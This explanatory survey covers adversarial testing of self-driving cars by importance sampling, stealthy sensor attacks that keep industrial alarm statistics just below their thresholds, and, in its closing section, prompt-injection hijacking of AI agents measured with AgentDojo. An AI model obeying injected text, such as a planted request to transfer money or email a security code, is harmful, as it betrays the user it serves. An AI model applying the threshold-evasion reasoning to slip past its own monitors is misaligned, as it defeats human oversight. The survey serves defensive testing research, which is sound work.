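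*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. The larger figures for deaths use the Gaussian, but they assume nearly 100 deaths, which is enough for a good approximation.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But the company would be putting 10,000 cars on the road before knowing whether they were safe, and any update that changed how they drive would cast doubt on whether the earlier miles still counted as evidence. Simulated driving endangers nobody, but it takes just as many miles if the situations are sampled at random.

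### Weighting each crash

Testers can produce crashes much sooner by making the surrounding traffic hostile. The share of runs that end in a crash then depends largely on how hostile they made it. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, looks for the most likely collision and does not estimate a rate. To get a rate, testers use importance sampling, a statistical method that weights each staged crash by how often normal traffic would have produced it:

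crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs x that ended in a crash.

Here n is the number of staged runs, P(x) is the probability of the other drivers' behaviour in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the adversarial traffic. If the adversary makes a manoeuvre 5,000 times as common as in normal traffic, each resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

In this invented example, testers stage 1,000 runs with one other driver.

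| Other driver | Probability in normal traffic | Probability in adversarial traffic | Weight | Staged runs | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in sharply | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 500 | 200 | 0.04 |
| Brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 250 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Drives normally | 0.9989 | 0.25 | 3.9956 | 250 | 0 | 0 |

The car crashed in 205 of the 1,000 runs, or 20.5%. The weights of those crashes add up to 0.06, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of 6 crashes per 100,000 normal runs. Random simulation would need about 700,000 runs to be equally precise. The weights also change the developer's priorities, because hard braking caused only 5 of the 205 staged crashes but accounts for a third of the estimated crash rate.

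### Crashes the adversary never stages

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, only if the adversary has some chance of producing every kind of run that could end in a crash. If the adversary in the example never brakes hard, the 0.02 drops out of the calculation and the estimate settles at 4 crashes per 100,000 runs, however long the test continues, with no sign in the results that a third of the crash rate is missing.

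A very small chance of braking satisfies the condition but hardly helps. If the adversary brakes hard in one run in 10,000, the weight is 10, and a braking crash occurs about once in 500,000 runs. Out of 500 tests of 1,000 runs each, about 499 would miss it and report roughly 4 crashes per 100,000 runs, while one would report about 1,000 per 100,000. The average of all 500 is correct, but developers don't run 500 tests. An adversary rewarded only for causing crashes can easily end up braking this rarely if it specialises in one other kind of crash. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) therefore trains several adversaries and mixes them.

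Long runs cause a similar problem, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the adversary doubles the probability of what happens at each of 100 steps, the weight is 2^−100, or about 10^−30, and a handful of runs with much larger weights will determine the estimate. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables, though a well-designed adversary can reduce it.

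### When the model of normal traffic is wrong

If real drivers cut in sharply once in 2,000 runs, five times as often as the example assumes, the true rate is 22 crashes per 100,000 runs, not the estimated 6. Staging more runs would narrow the error bars around that estimate but would not correct it.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) accept in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that a crash probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate how normal traffic behaves. They add that a search with an inaccurate traffic model can still find dangerous situations efficiently. A tester with such a model can therefore learn what to repair, but should not publish the estimated crash rate.

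### Six cars on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of highway in Emeryville, California, with the car under test and five others. To model normal traffic, they trained neural networks to imitate drivers filmed on that highway. The adversary could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of the network that drove the other cars, within limits that kept the driving reasonably human.

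The team measured danger by time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course or speed. Their search simulated a batch of runs, selected the most dangerous 1%, adjusted the probabilities of traffic behavior to make similar runs more likely, and repeated the process. The adversary learned to box in the car under test and to make the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

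The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that steered by lidar, a laser-based distance sensor.

| Time to collision below (seconds) | Random, 1.3 million runs | Adversarial, 100,000 runs | Random, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
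| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The adversary made estimates more precise for the rarest events but did not change the precision for the most common ones. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate is about two and a half standard errors below the one from 1.3 million random runs. The gap may be due to chance, but it could also arise if the adversary rarely produced some kinds of danger.

The comparison also leaves out the runs used to train the adversary, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for random simulation, the standard error for the rarest event would have been about 4.5 per million, half the adversary's standard error. For a second car, which steered mainly by camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate, the team trained the adversary with only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. That adversary produced dangerous runs up to 18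 times as often as random simulation.

### Traffic trained to misbehave at the right moment

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published by Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023, describes a method with a far larger gain. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful and teaches a learning algorithm very little about crashes. The researchers therefore discarded the moments with no prospect of a crash and trained on the rest, which removed 99.78% of the time steps on a two-lane highway.

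Their neural network sets only the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile move. All other cars behave normally, and so does that one most of the time. When behaviour is normal, P and q are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the weight doesn't change. The weights of long runs therefore vary less than they would if the adversary interfered at every step.

In runs of 400 metres, the car under test crashed about once in 310 runs with the trained traffic and once in 6.3 million with normal traffic, so the average staged crash counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the team needed 91,000 staged runs on average, compared with 190 million normal ones. They checked the result against 234 million normal runs, but those contained only about 37 crashes, too few to detect an error much smaller than a third.

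Feng and colleagues also tried training the adversary on data from its own runs. This version caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low. Anyone who judged the two adversaries by their share of crashes would have chosen the wrong one. The team fixed the problem by collecting the training data with a separate policy that stayed the same throughout.

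They also drove a real car on two test tracks while software added simulated traffic to what the car perceived. The estimate reached the 30% margin after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that normal traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs on each track, which is too many to drive as a check on the estimates. The margin is also calculated from those runs, so it doesn't account for kinds of crash that didn't occur in them, and the real uncertainty may be greater.

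### A thousand times the human rate

An overlapping team applied the method to Autoware.Universe, free driving software that researchers use widely, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). They estimated that the software has 3.01 × 10^−3 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. Their tests also showed that it could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Its developers then fixed these problems.

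One crash every 330 miles is frequent enough that the weighting was hardly necessary. About 14,000 miles of normal simulated traffic would have produced about 43 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within 30%. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes about 3,500 staged runs that took 936 hours. The method should save far more time on a commercial car that crashes about as rarely as a human driver.

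The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains where the normal traffic came from. The researchers made each simulated driver occasionally fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles, and adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. After such tuning, this close match is weak evidence that the model is right. Records of crashes between human drivers also contain little information about how people react to a car that stops in a roundabout for no reason. O'Kelly and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap in their highway data.

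Another limit is that the adversary decides when to act by estimating how dangerous a manoeuvre would be for a human driver, and uses this as a proxy for the danger to the software. Where a human would be in no danger, the traffic stays normal. A crash there still counts in full, but the test finds it no sooner than random simulation would. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so the search may be slow to find many of the failures that matter most.

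*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations are unrealistic because they are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and which situations arise. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers, although such records are sparse.

### An adversary that can be used again

The search that tested ACAS X returned a fixed list of seeds that replays one failure exactly. If a software update makes a car brake slightly earlier, the same sequence of moves may no longer cause a crash, even though the weakness remains. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) instead trained adversaries that choose each move according to the current situation, in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*.

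A chase on a grid illustrates the difference. Moving three squares up and two to the left traps the target from one starting position but fails from another. An adversary that had learned to react on a 4-by-4 grid caught the target from 163 of 240 starting positions (68%), compared with about 10% for one that moved at random. Without retraining, it caught a faster target 72.5% of the time. It also caught the target from 70% of positions on a 5-by-5 grid, but from 9% on a 10-by-10 grid.

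Qin and colleagues also proved that a trained adversary will still succeed after a software update if it made the old car fail by a wider margin than the update can change. For example, if the adversary forced the car 2 metres inside its safe following distance, an update that never alters the gap by more than 1 metre will not prevent the failure. In a driving simulator, they trained a lead car to make a car with adaptive cruise control run into it. The lead car had to obey the speed limit and keep moving. After two hours of training, it succeeded in about 55% of runs. In the driving experiments, they tested reuse only from new starting positions, not after a change to the car's software.

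Feng and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They used their trained traffic on a second driving model without retraining it, and still needed about 1,000 times fewer runs than with normal traffic. But reuse can also fail badly, as when the ship-steering network caused far fewer collisions after its target began turning the other way. Importance sampling offers some protection, because the weights depend on the traffic and not on the car's software. If an update removes the crashes an old adversary mostly causes, the weighted estimate is still right on average, provided the adversary has some chance of staging the crashes that remain. But a precise estimate may take many more runs.

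### Why the weights do not fit a deliberate attacker

Importance sampling needs P(x), the frequency of a behaviour when nobody is trying to cause a crash. An attacker's behaviour has no such frequency. In the invented example, a sharp cut-in makes the car crash 40% of the time, but each of these crashes has a weight of only 0.0002 because drivers seldom cut in like that. An attacker who knows about the weakness will cut in sharply every time, so the relevant crash rate is 40%.

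Estimating P from records of past attacks, much as insurers estimate burglary rates, can work for common crimes that change slowly. But attackers change their methods as they learn, so a weight based on last year's attacks would be smallest for a trick that nobody had yet discovered.

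## Industrial plants: alarm thresholds against an attacker who knows them

Engineers at a water or chemical plant cannot weight attacks by how often they occur, but they can calculate how much damage an attacker could do without setting off an alarm. That damage depends on the plant, the test that checks its sensor readings, and the threshold at which the test raises an alarm.

A plant controller works in a loop. Sensors report levels, temperatures or pressures, the controller compares them with target values, and pumps and valves carry out its commands. An attacker who can alter the readings on their way to the controller can cause damage without touching the pumps. If the controller receives a falsely low tank level, it will keep filling the tank until it overflows.

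### Measured minus predicted

The laws of physics allow the controller to check what it receives. For a water tank,

next level = present level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the base,

where the flows are the volumes that enter and leave in one time step. The difference between the measured and the predicted value is called the residual. It is rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and no model is perfect. Suppose the model predicts a level of 620 millimetres, the sensor reports 626, and residuals in normal operation have a standard deviation of 3. The residual is then 6 millimetres, or two standard deviations, which is nothing unusual.

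The chi-squared test combines the residuals of all the sensors into one number. For two sensors with independent noise, it is

z = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)²,

where r₁ and r₂ are the residuals and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The general form, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, also allows for sensors whose errors move together, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. The test raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α.

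Engineers usually choose α by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. If the noise follows the normal distribution, the chance that two sensors produce a z above α when nobody is attacking is

P(z > α) = e^(−α/2).

Setting this equal to the acceptable false alarm rate A gives α = −2 ln A. A 1% rate requires a threshold of 9.21, and a 10% rate requires 4.61. With one reading a minute, these thresholds produce about 14 and 144 false alarms a day. This is benign testing, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do below either threshold.

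### Adding up small deviations

The chi-squared test judges each reading separately and then forgets it. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b).

At each reading k, the test adds the new z to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance b. If the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero. If the total exceeds a threshold τ, the test raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. The test therefore raises no alarm for a single moderately large residual, but does for a run of them.

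The allowance b has to be larger than the average z in normal operation, which equals the number of sensors. With two sensors and b = 1.9, the total would tend to climb by 0.1 per reading until it caused a false alarm, however high the threshold τ. Murguia and Ruths (2017) prove in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that any b above the number of sensors prevents this drift. They also give a numerical method for finding the τ that produces a chosen false alarm rate, since no exact formula exists.

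A test that adds up z over a fixed number of recent readings lies between the two, as Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) explain in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*. With two sensors, a window of ten readings and a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 37.6. An attacker who holds z constant can then keep it no higher than 3.76 without raising an alarm, compared with 9.21 under the ordinary chi-squared test.

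### Holding the statistic at the limit

In a zero-alarm attack, the attacker keeps the test statistic at or just below its threshold. Murguia and Ruths assume an attacker who knows the plant model, the test and the threshold, and who can read and replace every sensor value. The attacker calculates the controller's predicted sensor values and reports them with the largest error that will not cause an alarm.

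The controller treats part of this error as news about the plant and updates its estimate accordingly. A stable plant gradually forgets each such push. If each push shifts the estimate by g√α and a fraction f of the shift remains after every time step, the total approaches

g√α × (1 + f + f² + …) = g√α / (1 − f).

With f = 0.9, the lasting error is ten times the effect of one push. The full bound has matrices in place of g and f, but the threshold enters it in the same way. The damage bound grows with the square root of the threshold because z is a sum of squares.

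Tightening the threshold therefore adds many false alarms for a modest reduction in possible damage. Halving α from 9.21 to 4.61 lowers the damage bound by only 29% but makes false alarms ten times as frequent. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) derives a bound that falls linearly with the threshold. The two results agree because the detector in that paper limits the size of the residual rather than its square. In simulations of 1,000 randomly drawn systems, the threshold could often be lowered to 75% of the level that rules out false alarms without significantly increasing them. The first reduction may therefore add few false alarms even if later ones add many.

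Against the cumulative-sum test, the attacker can use up the whole threshold τ with the first false reading. From then on z can be no larger than b on average, or the total will rise above τ. The lasting damage therefore depends on √b, and the chi-squared test permits √(α/b) times as much. With two sensors and b just above 2, this ratio is about 1.5 at a false alarm rate of 10% and 2.1 at 1%. The text of the paper puts it at "at least two times" over this range, but that does not follow from its own formula. In its simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, where α was 9.83 and b was 6, the ratio was 1.28, as the square root predicts. For the two tests to permit equal damage with two sensors, the chi-squared test would have to raise a false alarm on 37% of readings. (The paper gives 63%, which is the share without an alarm.)

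The cumulative sum is weaker than the chi-squared test against a single jolt. In the reactor, reducing b from 6 to 3.15 while keeping false alarms at 2% required raising τ from 4.1 to 12.3. An attacker who starts when the total is zero can then deliver one jolt of √(12.3 + 3.15), or 3.9 standard deviations, without setting off the alarm, compared with 3.1 under the chi-squared test. The effect fades, but that helps little if one jolt is enough to burst a pipe.

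Neither bound applies to a plant that is unstable without control, such as a reactor that heats itself faster and faster. The effect of each push on such a plant grows instead of fading, so an attacker can in theory cause unlimited damage without being detected by either test.

### Imitating the false alarms

An attentive operator might notice a zero-alarm attack because the false alarms stop. At a false-alarm rate of 1% and one reading a minute, the chance of a whole day without an alarm is about one in two million. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, therefore also consider the hidden attack, which sets off alarms exactly as often as noise normally does.

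If operators are used to alarms on 5% of readings, the attacker can exceed the threshold on 5% of readings. The chi-squared test raises the same alarm however far z exceeds the threshold, so the possible damage has no upper limit. In simulations with two sensors, however, the range of states the attacker could reach grew distinctly only when z on those readings was at least ten times the threshold.

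Hashemi and colleagues conclude that one threshold is not enough and that operators need a combination of detectors or a modified detector. Adding a second threshold at 30 looks promising. With two sensors, noise produces a z above 30 about once in 3.3 million readings, or once in six years at one reading a minute, so operators could treat every such alarm as an emergency. An attacker who stayed below 30 on the 5% of readings with an alarm, and below the ordinary threshold of 5.99 on the rest, would achieve an average push only 6% larger than an attacker who triggered no alarms. This defence depends on the noise following the normal distribution far into its tails, which a plant would have to check against its own records.

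### A detector that caught every attack on the list

The most thorough practical study of such attackers is *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016). The team began with a room-sized water treatment plant built for research, in which a controller keeps the water close to neutral by adding hydrochloric acid. The acid pump starts when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 damages membranes, pipes and sensors.

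The researchers connected a device to the plant's network that could alter messages in both directions. They set two tests to a false alarm probability of 1% each. One compared each residual with a threshold, and the other used a cumulative sum of the residuals' absolute values. In the first attack, the device reported a high pH so that the pump kept running, and both tests raised an alarm. In the second, the pump ignored commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped, and only the cumulative sum detected it. The team then tried several random attacks, and the cumulative sum detected them all.

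A conventional evaluation would have ended there, with a detection rate of 100%. Urbina and colleagues introduced an attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold, and at every step chose the most harmful false reading that would not cause an alarm. If the engineers lowered the threshold, the attacker adapted to the new one. Against a cumulative-sum test based on a linear model of the plant, this attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. Against the same test with the most detailed nonlinear model, the attack took more than five minutes. Better predictions gave the operators more time, but no model prevented the attack indefinitely.

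### Damage against time between false alarms

The detection rate can't be used to compare detectors against this attacker because it is zero for every detector and threshold. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause (vertical axis) against the average time between false alarms (horizontal axis). If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less damage.

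They use the time between false alarms instead of the false alarm rate, because a rate means little unless you know how often the test runs. At a rate of 0.1%, a test that runs once a second gives a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while one that runs every 30 seconds gives one about every eight hours.

They then applied the measure to a tank in the research plant. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker has to hide a difference of 0.3 metres by reporting a level that rises more slowly than the real one. In 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average, the test without memory allowed a large spill unless its threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The cumulative sum prevented overflow with a false alarm every 170 minutes on average, but that average is based on only about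 three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

The researchers also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large working water facility in the United States, with over 100 controllers. They could not attack it, so they calculated what false readings an attacker could have inserted into the recorded signals over ten minutes. With the cumulative sum, the attacker could again do less damage. Once the attacker had pushed the sum up to its threshold, raising the threshold further made no difference, which fits Murguia and Ruths' result that lasting damage does not depend on τ. Using a second, closely correlated signal to help predict the first restricted the attacker further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

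A third set of experiments simulated a power grid with a controller designed to hold the frequency at 60 hertz. The attacker controlled the equipment that carries out commands, rather than the sensors. The cumulative sum did better at all but the lowest thresholds, where false alarms came every two or three seconds. Models that included the controller's commands reduced the possible damage about tenfold compared with models that used only past readings.

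The attack's effect also depended on the type of controller. If the controller reacted only to the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz permanently. A controller that also added up past errors eventually brought the frequency back, but the temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can ruin generators. An operator may thus be able to reduce damage by changing the controller and leaving the alarm as it is. However, several controllers that add up past errors can destabilise a grid when they work in parallel.

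Urbina and colleagues used three settings because no single one is good for both axes of the curve. Records from a working plant give realistic false alarms but do not allow attacks. Simulations allow any attack, but their noise is less realistic, which makes their false alarms less realistic too. A research plant is a compromise, because the team could not run attacks that would damage it, such as switching real pumps on and off rapidly.

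### How a list of attacks changes the ranking

Testers usually compare detectors by running the same attacks against each one while varying the threshold. As with the invoice company's list, the results, including the ranking of the detectors, depend on which attacks they choose. The table uses the settings that Murguia and Ruths calculated for three sensors and a false alarm rate of 2%. It leaves out noise and starts the running total at zero.

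| Attack | Chi-squared test, threshold 9.83 | Cumulative sum, allowance 3.15 and threshold 12.3 |
|---|---|---|
| z = 12 on one reading | alarm | no alarm, since the total reaches only 8.85 |
| z = 9 on every reading | never an alarm | alarm on the third reading |

On a list with nine attacks of the first kind and one of the second, the chi-squared test detects 90% and the cumulative sum detects 10%. Reversing the proportions reverses the ranking. An attacker who knows the settings will avoid whichever of these attacks the test in use detects, so the relevant measure is the lasting damage each test permits. By the square-root formula, the chi-squared test permits 77% more than the cumulative sum.

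Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found this dependence on the list in practice. He tested 11 detectors by adding artificial disturbances to recorded data from two processes, a simulated chemical plant and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The ranking of the detectors changed more when he changed the disturbance than when he changed the process. He compared rankings with a coefficient that is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Its median was 0.60 between the two processes under the same disturbance. Between different disturbances on the same process, it was 0.42 for the real loop and 0.48 for the simulator.

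One of the 11 detectors reacts to how fast readings change. It separated four kinds of disturbance perfectly from normal data but did no better than chance when Blakely shifted readings by a constant amount, because a constant shift does not change the differences between successive readings. An average detection rate would hide this weakness, and an attacker who knew of it could evade the detector with a constant shift alone.

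### Changing the threshold at random

An operator might counter an attacker who knows the alarm threshold by repeatedly changing it. Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, work out when this helps. They model an operator who switches at random between a setting that limits possible damage but causes frequent false alarms and one that causes fewer false alarms but allows more damage. They compare the average damage under this switching with the damage under a fixed threshold whose time between false alarms is the average of the two.

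Whether switching randomly between two thresholds reduces the damage depends on the shape of Urbina and colleagues' curve. Random switching puts the operator on a straight line between two points on the curve. If the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards as the time between false alarms increases, that line lies below it, so switching reduces the damage. Where the curve is convex, the line lies above it and a fixed threshold is better.

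Anand and colleagues derive an exact condition for concavity for the chi-squared test with an even number of sensors, and it held for every combination they plotted. For the cumulative-sum test with one sensor, they prove concavity if the allowance is fixed and the damage grows linearly with the threshold. They confirmed the linear growth only in a numerical example, and the proof also relies on an approximate formula for the time between false alarms. Their counterexample is a chi-squared test with one sensor, where the curve is convex if more than about half of all readings cause false alarms. No plant would run a detector with that many false alarms, and the curve is convex there only because the graph plots the square of the damage.

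Switching therefore seems to help in practical settings. We can check this with the two thresholds derived earlier for two sensors. A false alarm rate of 10% means one false alarm every 10 readings, and 1% means one every 100. Damage is measured in units of √α.

| Setting | Readings between false alarms | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, by the paper's average | 55 | 2.59 |
| Fixed threshold of 8.01 | 55 | 2.83 |
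| Switching, by counting alarms | 18 | 2.59 |
| Fixed threshold of 5.80 | 18 | 2.41 |

By the paper's method, switching reduces the damage by 8.5%. The method averages the times between false alarms, which gives one false alarm in 55 readings. But the staff who answer the alarms experience the average of the rates. If an operator uses each setting half the time, 5.5% of readings, or one in 18, will be false alarms. A fixed threshold with the same number of false alarms permits less damage than switching does, so the 8.5% advantage comes from the way the paper averages.

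The calculation assumes that the attacker always knows which threshold is in force. Switching can still help if the attacker knows the two values but not the current one. An attacker that will not risk an alarm then has to stay below the lower threshold all the time, which limits the damage to 2.15, a modest 11% less than with the fixed threshold of 5.80.

### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

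A plant engineer could fairly object that no such attacker exists. The attacker must know the model, the threshold and every reading, and against the cumulative-sum test it must also know the running total. Murguia and Ruths call this last assumption strong because the total is never sent over the network. In the simulated power grid, the attacker even knew how much electricity consumers were about to use. A plant designed for such an attacker could accept hundreds of false alarms to prevent an attack that nobody can carry out.

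Hashemi and colleagues reply that engineers also design buildings for a thousand-year earthquake. If the damage from the strongest attacker is tolerable, so is the undetected damage from any weaker one, and nobody has to guess what real attackers know. A small bound on the damage is therefore reassuring, but a large one may reflect the generous assumptions about the attacker more than any real danger.

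Experiments can partly show how much the assumptions matter. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on a liquid-mixing system with industrial control hardware. The attacker consisted of two learning programs. One decided when to attack and for how long, and the other chose which messages between the controller and the equipment to delay. Their reward rose with the disturbance they caused and fell with the likelihood of detection. They aimed to slowly wear out valves and spoil the mixture. The table shows how much the attacker reduced the share of attacks that five neural-network detectors caught.

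| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Reduction in attacks detected |
|---|---|
| None (black-box) | 17% to 28% |
| Partial (gray-box) | 29% to 69% |
| Complete (white-box) | up to 99.95% |

An operator who tested only with the first attacker would badly underestimate the third. But the first row also supports the objection, since an attacker without inside knowledge still ran a considerable risk of detection. It makes sense to calculate the bound and then also test weaker attackers, to see how much of the possible damage depends on secrets that could leak.

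The bound covers only undetected damage, so an attacker willing to set off the alarm can do more. It also assumes that the attacker has limited access. Urbina and colleagues note that someone who controls all the sensors and equipment can drive the plant into any state while reporting exactly what the model predicts, which keeps the residual at the level of ordinary noise. Their own attacker chose the most harmful reading at each step, which does not always cause the most harm overall. Their measured curves therefore show the worst damage they found, whereas Murguia and Ruths' formula gives a true upper limit for its class of attacks.

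A large bound can also be less worrying if an attacker needs a long time to reach it. In a simulation in *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021), an attacker slowly shifted the reported liquid level in a chemical reactor and made the reactor overflow. The chi-squared test raised no alarm before the overflow, but the attack took 34 hours. The team proposes a separate warning that goes off when a stealthy attack could succeed from the plant's present state and the plant may be close to danger. Operators can use this warning to decide when to collect evidence or take precautions, although it does not show that anyone is attacking.

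### Detectors that learn what is normal

Many newer detectors replace the physical model with a neural network trained on records of normal operation. The detector raises an alarm when new readings differ too much from what the network has learned to reproduce or predict. Blakely's study compared such detectors with older statistical methods, including a close relative of the chi-squared test. He allowed each a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a test that runs every 30 seconds. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged, for the seven disturbances he could apply to both processes.

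| Disturbance | Statistical, real loop | Neural, real loop | Statistical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
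| Small changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors performed respectably on the simulator but were nearly useless on real data. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical group, which had four detectors to the neural group's two. The test periods also lay within the training data, which may have affected the two types differently. But the gap is probably too wide to be explained by the number of detectors alone. Blakely did not let the disturbances adapt to the detectors, so an attacker who knew the detectors would probably do better still. No detector caught a replay, in which the attacker substitutes genuine readings from an earlier period.

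Earlier work shows that an adaptive attacker may need to control only a few sensors. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on a water treatment system from a neural detector by falsifying an average of 2.87 of its 12 sensors. Replay attacks required more control in a study by Erba and colleagues, where they worked poorly if the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the signals. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that changes only when messages arrive and alters no values, so a detector that checks whether values are physically plausible could miss it.

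*PIA* (2026) offers an explanation for why learned detectors are weak in water networks. Daily demand and pumps switching on and off cause the largest variations in normal data, so a detector mostly learns those patterns. A moderate false offset or a plausible replay stays within them. *PIA* proposes using an AI agent to write a short list of physical relations between readings, which an engineer can review before the detector goes into service. Each component appears in several overlapping relations, so an attacker who falsifies one reading has to falsify others well beyond the component under attack to keep the relations consistent. Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage when they predicted one signal from another, and in both cases it disappears if the attacker can falsify every reading involved.

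## AI agents hijacked through the data they read: how the attacker's effort changes the result

An AI agent that reads email can't check it against a physical prediction, as a plant controller can with a sensor reading, and the agent's instructions and data arrive in the same form. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the file as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are also text, and only the model's training inclines it to obey some parts and not others. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If somebody has added a line to the file asking for a transfer to another account, the model may make the transfer. Adding such a line is a form of prompt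 injection, and researchers call it hijacking when it succeeds.

Models often follow injections they can recognise. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to classify web pages as attacks or harmless and, in a separate test, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. A developer could therefore have a model check each page before the agent reads it, but the check would raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall detection score of the general-purpose models, flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

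### Simulated offices, banks and travel agencies

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built, lets testers attack agents without harming anyone. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage, as well as a travel agency, a chat workspace and an online bank. Its user tasks are ordinary requests, such as booking a hotel, and its injection tasks are attackers' goals, such as getting the agent to email a security code to a stranger. Testers insert the attack text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an incoming email or on a web page.

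AgentDojo reports three scores:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking;
- utility under attack, the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, which is the usual attack success rate, counted over attack cases.

Ordinary code computes the scores by checking the state of the simulated environment, such as whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Benign utility reveals when an agent is safe only because it does nothing, such as a payment agent that never makes a payment.

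AgentDojo pairs every user task in an environment with every injection task there. The first version, from 2024, had 629 pairs, 240 of them in the office. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, used a later version with 949 pairs. All 320 additional pairs are in the office, the hardest environment to attack. They ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. It succeeded in 24.6% of the pairs outside the office but only 10.4% overall, which implies about 0.5% in the office. With the 2024 mix of pairs, the same results would average about 15%. The added office tasks therefore lower the overall success rate by about a third, which makes the model look safer.

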